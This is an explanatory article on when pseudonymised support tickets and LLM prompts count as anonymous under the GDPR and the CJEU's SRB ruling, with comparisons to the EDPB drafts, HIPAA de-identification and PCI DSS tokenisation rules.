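The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a firm that has replaced the names and card numbers in its support tickets needs to know whether the result is anonymous or only pseudonymised. If it is pseudonymised, the firm still needs a legal basis for using it, must keep it secure and must tell customers who receives it. Replacing the names and numbers helps the firm meet these duties. The same text can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank.

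### Pseudonymisation and the means test

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data counts as pseudonymised only if nobody can tie it to a person without additional information, here the vault or the key, and the organisation keeps that information separate and protected. A firm that stores the vault beside the cleaned tickets and lets the same staff open both probably doesn't meet this definition, however good its surrogates are.

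Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The law's preamble lists objective factors to consider, such as the cost and time of identification, the available technology and how it is developing. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a method does not count if the law prohibits it or if it is impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

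Two earlier cases show how the test works. In *Breyer* (2016), a website operator kept visitors' internet addresses, which did not include names. The visitors were still identifiable because the operator had a legal way to obtain the identifying information from a third party. In *OC v Commission* (2024), an EU body had published a press release about a person without naming them. The court asked whether readers could identify the person by combining the text with information on the internet. Marrick's ticket raises the same question, since a reader needs only the harbour office's website to work out who it is about.

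### The bank's shareholders and their comments

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular into resolution in June 2017. It later had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors, and invited them to comment. They registered with proof of identity, then answered seven questions on an online form, which assigned each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments had no access to the register that linked codes to people.

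The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. After removing duplicates and sorting the rest by theme, it sent 1,104 of them to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Deloitte received the codes but never had access to the register. Stalla-Bourdillon notes in *Between nuance and caution*, her commentary on the case, that Deloitte also couldn't tell whether a comment came from one participant or several. In a language model pipeline, the code would be a random surrogate and the register would be the vault. Each comment had its own code, so the codes didn't link one person's comments to each other the way a fixed surrogate would.

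The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints about the SRB, whose privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people, but took no further measures because of the protections the SRB had used. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

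On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back for a remaining point about good administration. It held that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them, and the EDPS didn't have to analyse them further to establish this. The Court also rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte if it cannot undo the protective measures and those measures also prevent it from identifying people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources.

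The judges did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, because they settled the case on the third question. An organisation must inform people when it collects their data, so that they can decide whether to hand it over. The Court therefore assessed the data from the SRB's point of view at the time of collection, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone later, and the SRB knew who everyone was.

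The judgment concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court interprets its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the transparency duties are also identical. When the boat-parts firm collects Marrick's ticket, it must therefore tell her that a model provider will receive data from the ticket, or at least name the category of recipient. Using surrogates doesn't remove this duty. Her husband's case is less clear because he gave the firm nothing, and the GDPR has a separate article, with more exceptions, for data obtained from somebody else.

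The second condition is harder to meet for running text. Deloitte received short answers about a bank valuation, whereas customers' letters often describe a job, a town and a family. A provider that can't open the vault meets the first condition, but if it can search the web, it fails the second for Marrick's ticket.

The Court also held that data a recipient can't attribute to a person may still be personal when passed to a third party. They are personal for that transfer, and for what the third party does with them, if nobody can rule out that the third party has reasonable means of identification. A firm therefore can't make a ticket permanently anonymous by first giving it to somebody who doesn't know Port Carrow.

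### The regulators' draft on anonymisation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the regulators' joint body, adopted its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion. The law firm Sidley expects most of the draft to survive, because earlier draft guidelines usually have (*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

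In the EDPB draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one example, websites send an advertising company a pseudonym computed from each visitor's device settings, and the company uses it to track visitors across sites and choose their adverts. The visitors are identifiable for the company although it knows none of their names. If a firm's assistant gave the customer represented by a surrogate slower service because of her past complaints, the surrogate would identify her in the same sense.

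The EDPB goes through several reasons a firm might give for believing that nobody will identify its customers:

- **Lack of skill.** A business partner that can't carry out an identification itself may be able to hire somebody who can, and that counts as one of its means.
- **Lack of motive.** The EDPB cautions against relying on this, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.
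- **A law against it.** Firms can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier break-ins.
- **A contract against it.** The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. It can only add to technical measures.

Under the third point, the vault's security affects whether the cleaned text is anonymous. In the EDPB's example, a media company gives a public authority data that can be linked to individuals only with information on the company's own servers. The servers' security is becoming outdated, and hackers have broken into similar companies. The data are anonymous for the authority, but not for criminals who could intercept the data and also reach the servers. The boat-parts firm would be in the same position if a thief could plausibly copy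 both its cleaned tickets and its vault.

The fourth point applies to agreements like those between Salesforce and its model providers. These contracts reduce the risk, but under the draft they can't make a readable ticket anonymous.

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If the firm cleans 10,000 tickets and Marrick's is the only one that reveals its writer, the firm has to treat the whole collection as containing personal data unless it handles her ticket separately. A low average re-identification rate therefore doesn't show that a dataset is anonymous, because one reliable match is enough to make it personal data.

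The match does have to be reliable. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone uses a dataset to estimate employees' salaries and gets one right but can't tell which, so the technique doesn't identify anybody. Wen and Li found that language models with web search can often distinguish correct matches from incorrect ones.

### Three criteria and two approaches

Under the EDPB's list, data need no detailed test if they contain names or phone numbers, use pseudonyms that are easy to reverse, or lack direct identifiers but clearly contain details that can identify people. Marrick's ticket belongs to the last group, so the firm needs no further test. For less obvious text, the draft sets three criteria.

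**No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one person. Letters will rarely pass, because almost every letter has its own combination of order, date and complaint. The choice of surrogate also matters, because a record includes everything in the data known to relate to the same person, and larger records are more likely to be unique. A fixed surrogate for Marrick makes her five tickets one record, whereas a new surrogate in each ticket may make them five smaller records if nothing else links them.

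**No Linkage** requires that nobody can connect the data with information about the same person elsewhere. Sidley points out that a probable connection counts as well as a certain one. The EDPB expects data to pass if they are not recorded anywhere else and don't correlate with anything that is, as with answers to an opinion poll that omits demographic details. "Harbour master in Port Carrow" fails because the town publishes it. An order number could also fail if the delivery company holds the same number with a name.

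**No Inference** requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depend on the data, and go beyond what general knowledge would reveal. Somebody may conclude from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but this conclusion is based on the population at large, whereas the conclusion that Marrick's husband has had a heart operation is based only on her ticket.

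The EDPB offers a way to check whether a conclusion depends on one person's data. The firm produces one result from the full dataset and another from a copy without that person's records. If the conclusion follows only from the first, that result contains information about the person. Differentially private (DP) training limits how much the two results can differ, so a small ε should make this criterion easier to meet. With the ε of 8 that Lukas and colleagues used, the formal limit alone would prove little, and the firm would also need tests.

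Data that pass all three criteria count as anonymous. If they fail one, the firm has to look further. For example, a letter may say only "My parcel is late, please check", with a surrogate in place of the name. Even if the letter is unique in the archive, a stranger has nothing to connect it with, so the firm can conclude that the letter on its own doesn't single anybody out for that stranger.

A firm can apply the criteria in two ways. In the contextual approach, it lists everybody who might obtain the data and asks what each of them could do. This follows the legal standard exactly, but a firm that overlooks somebody's abilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous. In the simplified approach, it treats a method available to anyone as available to everyone. That may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal, which restricts how it can use the data but doesn't break the law. The EDPB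 suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears. Other parties can't use the simplified approach to prove that a firm has broken the GDPR.

The draft illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute that holds a table of medical data, including patients' sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knew these details about a patient, and also knew that the patient was in the table, could learn more about them. The institute assumes that the table might leak over the years, through hackers or a mistake, but considers it extremely unlikely that the leak would reach a friend or relative who knows that a patient is in it. This argument is weaker for a firm with an archive of tickets, because a letter such as Marrick's itself reveals that its writer is in the archive.

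### Encryption and cheaper searches

The EDPB draft doesn't count encryption as anonymisation, but encryption can support anonymisation by limiting who can read the data. The firm has to ask whether others who don't currently have the key could still decrypt the data, for instance by breaking the cipher. For FPE, the answer depends on the method and the domain. A sixteen-digit card number encrypted with FF1 should pass this test, but a birth date encrypted with FF3 is much more doubtful because of the published attacks on small domains.

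A person is also identifiable if a holder of the data can reasonably get help from whoever controls the decryption. The EDPB counts a legal way to obtain the additional information as a means reasonably likely to be used. The same data can therefore be personal data for a police force that can lawfully demand the firm's key, but may not be for a rival shop that cannot.

The other main change since the 2014 opinion is that identifying people has become cheaper. The EDPB observes that most documented techniques already run on ordinary computers, and expects AI, "especially agentic AI", to make them cheaper still. Agents can also gather public information scattered over many sites, which used to take up most of an investigator's time. Li's attempts to name interviewed scientists cost so little that it is hard to argue that a search takes disproportionate effort, at least when the person's job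 and projects are described online.

A dataset can therefore stop being anonymous without anyone changing it. The EDPB recommends checking anonymity periodically, and reassessing it after a security incident if the earlier assessment relied on information staying secret. If thieves copied the firm's vault, the firm would have to reassess every recipient for whom it had treated the cleaned tickets as anonymous, and might have to report a data breach.

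Under the draft, firms also shouldn't call data "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. A privacy notice that uses those terms for Marrick's ticket because software has masked her name would mislead customers.

### A model provider working for the firm

Most firms use a language model as a service, so the provider answers prompts on the firm's instructions. The firm is the controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to process the data, and the provider is the processor. Under paragraph 15 of the EDPB draft, the controller's perspective determines whether the information is personal data for both.

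In one EDPB example, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the extracts are personal data for the agency as well. In a contrasting example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to study and never returns the data. The institute may assess from its own position whether the extracts are personal data.

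A provider that receives CARD_1 and NAME_1 from the boat-parts firm is in the same position as the agency. The firm has the list that turns NAME_1 back into Helen Marrick, so the prompt is personal data for the provider, even if nobody there could find out who she is. This also applies to the late-parcel customer's letter, which contains no clues to the customer's identity. The result is the same with vault surrogates or FPE.

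The firm therefore needs a data processing contract with the provider, and the provider must secure the prompts, keep records of its processing and tell the firm about breaches. If the provider is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers apply too. The Court of Justice held that the law can't impose duties that depend on identifying people if an organisation has no way to identify them, but most of the duties above don't require the provider to know who the customers are.

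The position changes if the provider uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training its next model. It then decides why and how to process the data, and its own ability to identify people matters. A large AI company has web search, strong models and perhaps data about the same people from other services, so it would find it hard to show that Marrick was unidentifiable, though the letter about the late parcel might be anonymous to it. The firm would still be disclosing data that is personal from its own point of view, and would need a legal basis.

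The EDPB bases paragraph 15 on the GDPR's aim of stopping firms from escaping its rules by outsourcing. No court has confirmed paragraph 15. In the SRB case, the EDPS argued that Deloitte's contract with the SRB made a full study of Deloitte's abilities unnecessary, but the Court of Justice of the EU decided the case without examining that argument. The Court's first condition for Deloitte refers to processing "under its control", which may mean that the Court had an independent recipient in mind. Opponents of paragraph 15 can reply that the Court considered Deloitte's own perspective even though Deloitte was working for the SRB.

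### The earlier guidelines on pseudonymisation

The EDPB published its draft Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the judgment. Under that draft, a firm chooses the group of people who must not be able to attribute the data to individuals. The EDPB calls this group the pseudonymisation domain, and it could be a department or an outside provider. The firm then has to consider what the group's members can find out, including from public sources.

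By that standard, replacing Marrick's name isn't effective pseudonymisation against anyone with web access, because they could find her name from her job and town without the vault. It would be effective for the letter about the late parcel. The firm's pseudonymisation software processed both letters, but the legal benefit depends on the content of each.

The 2025 draft also treated pseudonymised data as personal even if one party held the data and another held the key. The judgment qualified this by allowing the data to be anonymous for the party without the key. The guidelines were still unfinished in December 2025, when the EDPB held a public event partly to help it complete them.

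### When a trained model is anonymous

A model trained on personal data is a further case because it contains parameters instead of records. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous and asked regulators to judge each one separately. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used, that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training text directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

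Regulators can ask for evidence, such as how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it limited memorisation, and how the model held up against known attacks. Replacing identifiers before training counts in the developer's favour, but the developer still has to test the finished model. The draft on anonymisation says that a prompt that draws out new, specific and meaningful information about a person violates No Inference. It also covers membership inference, with the example of a dataset from which somebody can infer that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

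Suppose the firm trains a model on tickets with placeholders. If the model can reproduce the sentence about the harbour master, it contains personal data about Marrick and her husband, although her name was not in the training data. If the firm removes such details before training and extraction tests find nothing, it has a reasonable case that the model is anonymous. The case is weaker if the firm tested only for names and card numbers. The GDPR applies to the training in both cases, because the firm used personal data for it. The information about the husband's operation is health data, for which the law sets stricter conditions.

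### The ticket on each route

The table shows the results of these tests for two tickets after replacement. The first is Marrick's, and the second contains only a statement that a parcel is late. The results assume that the firm keeps the originals or a way to restore them, and that the final guidelines keep paragraph 15.

| Route | Whose perspective counts | Marrick's ticket | Late parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
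| Prompt to a provider working for the firm | The firm's | Personal | Personal |
| Prompt that the provider reuses for itself | The provider's | Personal | May be anonymous |
| Store of cleaned tickets for retrieval | The firm's, also for a hosting company | Personal | Personal |
| Published set of cleaned tickets | Anyone who may obtain it | Personal | May be anonymous |
| Fine-tuned model open to the public | Anyone who may query it | Personal if the model can reveal her details | Probably anonymous |
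| Payment call from an agent | The payment service's or the firm's | Personal, because the call contains the real card number | Personal if the call contains a real card number |

The letter about the late parcel could become anonymous in the firm's own store if the firm deleted the original letter, its entry in the vault and any other record that matched it. Discarding only the encryption key wouldn't be enough while the original remained in another system. The two letters would have to be kept separate in a published set, because Marrick's would otherwise bring the whole set under the GDPR.

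The layer of an agent that turns tokens back into the original values holds the "additional information" in the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation. The firm has to protect the table that links tokens to values and keep it separate from the model's logs and notes. If the layer also writes restored values into those logs, they contain ordinary personal data and the firm can't claim to have pseudonymised them.

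### The dispute over the recipient's view

The EDPS and the EDPB opposed the recipient's view before the Court of Justice. They argued that personal data remain personal when passed to someone without the key. Otherwise, they said, a controller could take data out of the law's reach by separating them from the names, and recipients could share, publish or export them without restriction while the people concerned still faced risks. In its oral argument, EDPS (2025) relied on *IAB Europe*, an earlier judgment in which data could be personal even though an organisation had no direct access to identifying information.

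The SRB and the European Commission argued the opposite, and the Court largely agreed. If pseudonymised data were personal for everyone, the test of reasonable means would have no purpose. The Court's rule on later transfers addresses the concern that data could escape the law, because the data become personal again once they may reach someone who could identify people.

The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* describes an event at which 115 participants, 61 of them from companies and business associations, spent much of the discussion disagreeing about how much a sender can know in practice about the recipients of its data. Some pointed out that processors may use subcontractors whose identity is a trade secret, that recipients change, and that large cloud and AI providers are far better at re-identification than the firms that send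 them data. Others replied that a sender's ignorance is no excuse, and that regulators should presume data to be personal for the recipient until somebody documents that it is not.

They also disagreed about whether the processor's own abilities should count, a question that paragraph 15 later addressed. Some wanted them to count, so that a firm could send effectively pseudonymised data to a service provider as anonymous data. Others said that a processor acts for the controller and must share the controller's perspective. The draft adopts the second view. Some also wanted to exclude illegal attacks by hackers entirely, while others wanted to include them, and the draft takes a middle position.

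Views also differ on how often the judgment will help. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, predicts that companies receiving pseudonymised data to train AI models will welcome the judgment, since they may be able to conclude that the data are not personal. Some participants at the event thought such cases would be extremely rare.

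The scepticism seems justified for free text. Most customers' letters contain something about their writers, and a recipient with web search has more ways to use it to identify them than Deloitte had with comments on a bank valuation. Both sides of the dispute would reach the same result for Marrick's ticket, but they would disagree about short letters without personal details and about tables with surrogates in every identifying column.

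### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law to simplify several EU digital rules. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes three sentences that the proposal would add to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for everyone merely because somebody else could identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could do so.

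The first two sentences roughly follow the judgment in the SRB case. The third departs from it, because the Court held that data can become personal for the sender, indirectly, when the sender makes them available to someone able to identify people. The second sentence, read literally, might also have allowed a model provider to treat prompts with replaced values as anonymous while working for a firm that held the vault. Marrick's ticket would have remained personal data for a provider that could look up the harbour office.

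The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states' governments removed the change in a Council of the EU draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in *The Digital Omnibus*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the governments' later drafts, arguing that the regulators who had made the GDPR a "law of everything" would keep control over how to interpret it.

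When EU governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, they kept the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that their text has new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. A note from the Council of the EU describes a plan for the EDPB to issue a formal opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The opinion wouldn't bind firms directly, but it would give national regulators a common standard.

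Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its position, which it had not done by late October. Its members had by then tabled many amendments, and *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online tracking rules. Until a new law passes, the current definition applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SRB case.

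## Health, payment card and other national rules

Under the GDPR, a firm has to consider whether anybody could reasonably identify the person in a text. US health privacy law instead accepts either the removal of a set list of details or an expert's estimate of the risk. Under the payment card industry's standard, the result depends mostly on who holds the encryption key or token vault. The same protected text can therefore meet one rule but not another.

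### The list in US health law

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. A boat-parts firm is none of these, so HIPAA doesn't protect the sentence in the firm's ticket system about the operation on Marrick's husband. If she sent a similar letter to a US hospital that had treated him, the hospital would have to protect it.

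Once the hospital has de-identified the letter, the rule no longer restricts what the hospital does with it. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the US government's online eCFR, gives two ways to de-identify a letter. In the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of detail about the patient and about his relatives, employers and household members. These include names, account numbers, almost every place smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year.

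Marrick's letter would lose her name, the card number, "Port Carrow", "9 September" and the day and month of her birth, which is more than the boat-parts firm's detector removes. The last item on the list is any other unique number, characteristic or code. HHS counts an occupation as such a characteristic if it distinguishes the patient, as in the earlier example of the university president. "Harbour master" is less clear, because many towns have one, but the letter may still name the state, and some states have few harbours.

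HIPAA's Safe Harbor method applies to free text in the same way as to tables. A listed identifier must be removed wherever it is recognisable as one, and the rule sets no acceptable error rate. If a hospital's detector misses a name in a letter, that letter does not meet the standard. HHS makes some allowance for real ambiguity, such as a note of "5/97" that could be a date or a ratio.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify the patient from what remains. HHS interprets this narrowly. Reading studies of re-identification doesn't by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, so it could know of Wen and Li's results with web search and still rely on the list. If it ran the same kind of test on its own letters and a model named some of the writers, it would have actual knowledge about those letters and would have to remove more. Safe Harbor doesn't require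 such a test, and a hospital that wants the simplest route has little reason to run one.

### A social security number and its surrogate

The rule allows a hospital to put a code in each de-identified record so that it can find the patient again, on two conditions. First, the code must be "not derived from or related to information about the individual" and not otherwise capable of being translated to identify them. Second, the hospital must not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or disclose how to reverse it.

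A hospital could replace the made-up social security number 987-65-4321 with 402-91-8736 in two ways. If it draws the surrogate at random and records the pair in a vault, the surrogate doesn't depend on any information about the patient, so it meets the first condition. If it calculates the surrogate by encrypting the number with FF1, the result looks the same but is derived from information about the individual, however strong the cipher is. HHS confirms that Safe Harbor generally requires removing codes derived from patient information, and it also rules out partial values such as initials or the last four digits of a social security number.

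The guidance is more flexible when an expert assesses the data. An expert may approve codes that a cryptographic hash function produced from patient information, provided nobody discloses the key. A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length code that software can't run backwards. Without a key, a hash of a social security number gives little protection, because a computer that tries ten million numbers a second can hash all one billion possibilities in 100 seconds and look for a match. HHS treats the unkeyed hash as an identifying code.

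HHS doesn't mention reversible encryption in this passage. An expert could reasonably treat FPE like a keyed hash, because in both cases an outsider without the key learns little, and whoever has the key can recover the number, either by decrypting the FPE output or by trying all billion numbers against the hash. But this is an argument by analogy, and the hospital would need it in writing from the expert. The hospital could avoid the question by using a random surrogate instead.

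The second condition affects deterministic replacement. If a hospital uses one surrogate for a patient in its own retrieval store, its billing system and a dataset it releases, it is arguably using the code for more than re-identifying the patient. Separate surrogates for the released dataset would avoid this.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can keep the token vault and still treat the text as de-identified, because the rule expressly allows it to keep a means of re-identifying patients. If it re-identifies a patient, HIPAA protects the record again. Under the European regulators' draft, by contrast, a prompt remains personal data for a provider working for a firm that holds the vault.

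### The expert's estimate

The other HIPAA route, Expert Determination, suits text that would be useless without dates and places. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the text, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the method and results.

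HHS sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree or certificate. Its guidance suggests asking whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it also appears with a name in another source, and how well it distinguishes one person from another. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postcode single out about 0.04 per cent of US residents. Full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode single out over 50 per cent.

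The risk also depends on what the other source costs. HHS noted in its 2012 guidance that the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina. After studies like Li's, an expert who assesses letters today would also have to treat a language model with web search as something a recipient can reasonably obtain.

Some experts limit their certificates to a fixed period because technology and public information change. The rule doesn't require this, but it seems sensible for letters. HHS says that data already released don't automatically lose their status when a certificate ends.

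An expert's estimate can include factors that the list ignores, such as a detector's miss rate and limits on who receives the text. But the expert has to examine what the letters contain, because uniqueness figures for postcodes and birth dates don't measure how easily a description such as "the harbour master's husband" could identify someone.

HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set. eCFR lists 16 kinds of identifier that must be removed, but towns, dates and unusual jobs may stay. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone, and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. The data remain protected health information. For research, a hospital could fine-tune a model on letters in this form, but it couldn't publish the letters.

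### When a card number leaves the audit

The payment card rules are much narrower, protecting only card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded, writes them, and the networks and the banks that handle shops' card payments enforce them. An assessor examines every system that is "in scope". Under the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), these are systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to those, and anything else that could affect the security of the data. Version 4.0.1 of the standard was still the published edition when the council asked for comments between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

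Marrick put her card number in an ordinary letter, and the standard treats this as card data received through an unintended channel. The firm can either bring its ticket inbox into scope and secure it, or securely delete the number and take steps to stop customers from sending card numbers that way. A detector that reads the number to replace it processes card data, so it is also in scope.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026) repeats that encrypting card numbers is not enough on its own to take a firm out of scope. Under the standard, systems that encrypt, decrypt or manage keys are in scope, and so is any ciphertext that is in the same environment as the key or accessible to someone with access to the key.

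The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service* (2026) allows a service provider that receives only encrypted card data to consider it out of scope if the provider has no access to the keys or the readable numbers. In one of the standard's examples, a company stores encrypted backups for its customers and never handles the keys. It can leave the backups out of its own scope, but it still has to control access to the storage.

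By this reasoning, a model provider that receives a card number encrypted with FF1, and has no key, may be able to treat that number as out of scope. The provider could still look up the harbour office, but this makes no difference because the standard protects the card, not the letter writer's identity. The exemption is only for providers that receive all card data encrypted, so it would not apply if the detector missed a card number and the provider received it in readable form.

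### Tokens, vaults and reversible encryption

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) supplement the standard and don't replace any of its requirements. To be out of scope, a system may hold only tokens, and nobody should be able to work out a card number from them, even using other tokens whose card numbers are known. The system must also be isolated from the vault, the keys and anything that can request detokenisation. If it held card numbers before, the firm must check that no traces remain.

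Custody is decisive because, under the guidelines, a token's treatment depends on what its holder can exchange it for. If the shop can recover the card number, its environment is in scope, so the council recommends systems in which the shop never needs to recover it. In Marrick's case, a payment company could hold the vault and accept the token for the refund, and the firm would never see the card number again.

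Under the guidelines, a token made by reversible encryption, such as an FPE surrogate, counts as an encrypted card number, which may bring further requirements. In 2011 the PCI Security Standards Council was still considering how these tokens affect scope. Under the later rules on encrypted data, the result is much the same and depends on who has the key. The council has no validation programme for its separate guidelines on tokenisation products, so a vendor's claim that a product follows them is the vendor's own assessment.

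Tokens that keep the card number's format are also harder for an assessor to check, because a sixteen-digit surrogate looks like a real card number. The firm may need a special tool to tell them apart. A placeholder such as CARD_1 doesn't have this problem. The guidelines recommend having a way to distinguish tokens from real card numbers, since otherwise a firm may mistake unprotected card numbers for tokens. They also warn against keeping a hashed card number next to a shortened one, because an attacker who has both can easily recover the full number by trying the missing digits. In a ticket, the phrase "my card ending in 1111" can supply part of the shortened number.

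The guidelines exclude security codes and PINs from tokenisation, so if Marrick had added the three-digit security code from her card, the firm couldn't have kept it as a token.

### The council's advice on AI

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (September 2025) apply this approach to AI systems. They are guidance, apart from the reminder that existing standards apply to AI systems as they do to any other. They advise firms to remove sensitive data and secrets from training text and to keep cryptographic keys and unprotected card data away from the AI system. For agents that need some form of card data to make payments, they suggest payment tokens or single-use card numbers. Where the full number isn't needed, they suggest shortened numbers or numbers encrypted except for the leading digits that identify the bank.

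FPE could produce this last form, though encrypting only the middle six digits just meets the minimum domain size in NIST's draft.

The principles also recommend logs detailed enough to audit the prompts and reasoning behind an AI system's output. These logs have to contain CARD_1 rather than the restored card number, or the log storage comes into scope too.

The 2011 guidelines warn that a token that can start a payment may be worth as much to a thief as the card number, and may be in scope even if nobody can turn it back into that number. CARD_1 is only a label in a support ticket, but it works as a means of payment inside a system where an agent can charge £60 to it. The agent's call also makes the restoring layer fetch the card number, which gives the agent a path to detokenisation. An assessor could reasonably put the agent's software in scope even though the model never reads a card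 number. The guidelines tell shops to ask their bank or the card network in such cases.

### Three other regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against a firm that makes false claims about anonymity. In a July 2024 post, its staff said that hashing does not make data anonymous. An unchanging hash lets companies track a person over time even if nobody reverses it. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed e-mail addresses that Facebook could match to its own users. The same objection applies to any surrogate that a recipient can match or track, including FPE output under a fixed key and tweak.

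The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published its guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation in March 2025. Like the EU's Court of Justice, it accepts that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for somebody who can't reverse the process. To check this, it recommends the motivated intruder test. The imagined intruder has no prior knowledge of the person but wants to identify them, is reasonably competent, and can use the internet, libraries and ordinary enquiries. The intruder isn't assumed to have specialist hacking skills or to commit crimes. Marrick's letter fails this test because one search is enough to identify the person, but the letter that only reports a late parcel would probably pass.

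South Korea gives pseudonymised data a legal status of its own. Since 2020 its Personal Information Protection Act has let organisations use such data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public-interest archiving. They must store the information needed to reverse the process separately, and may not use the data to identify anyone. In 2024 the country's regulator extended its guidance to unstructured data such as text, images and speech. Because software misses things, the regulator advises organisations to keep evidence that their tools are reliable and to have people check the results.

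The regulator's August 2025 guide to generative AI distinguishes between using a model through a provider's service, adapting an existing model and developing a new one. It recommends safeguards for the training data, the model and the surrounding system, so cleaning the text before training is only part of what a developer should do. Fine-tuning a model on cleaned letters may qualify as research, but answering Marrick's refund request doesn't, so a firm would need another legal basis for that.

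### What a pipeline can prove

The rules accept four kinds of evidence, which differ in how well they work for letters.

| Evidence | Where it counts | What the organisation has to show | Weakness with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of removed details | HIPAA Safe Harbor | Every listed identifier is gone, and it doesn't know that the rest identifies anyone | One missed name breaks the condition |
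| Expert's estimate | HIPAA Expert Determination | A documented finding that the risk is very small for the expected recipients | The expert has to judge phrases that standard population figures don't cover |
| Separate key or vault | Payment card scope; one requirement in South Korea | The holder of the surrogates can't reverse them | It proves nothing about the other words |
| Documented test | UK guidance; South Korean checks of unstructured data | Somebody looked for people who could still be identified | The result depends on the tools and effort of the tester |

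Fine-tuning is the easiest route to document because the firm cleans one export before training and can take as long as it needs to examine it. The firm can have people check a sample and can run the re-identification test described earlier. An expert can then assess a fixed set of letters. The finished model still needs its own extraction tests.

A retrieval store grows every day, so a finding about last month's letters doesn't cover today's. HHS refers to determinations about either a dataset or the method that produced it. Certifying the method is more practical here, with repeated checks on new letters. Key separation is easy to show as long as the store and the search software can't query the vault directly.

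An agent can show separation for card numbers if the layer that restores them is isolated and checks which tool receives them. It can rarely meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor list for health data, because a task such as moving a hospital appointment needs the day and month, which Safe Harbor removes. The hospital would then usually have to send protected information to the model provider under a contract that makes the provider its business associate, HIPAA's term for a company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf. Surrogates would still keep names and numbers from the provider, but the conversation would remain subject to HIPAA.
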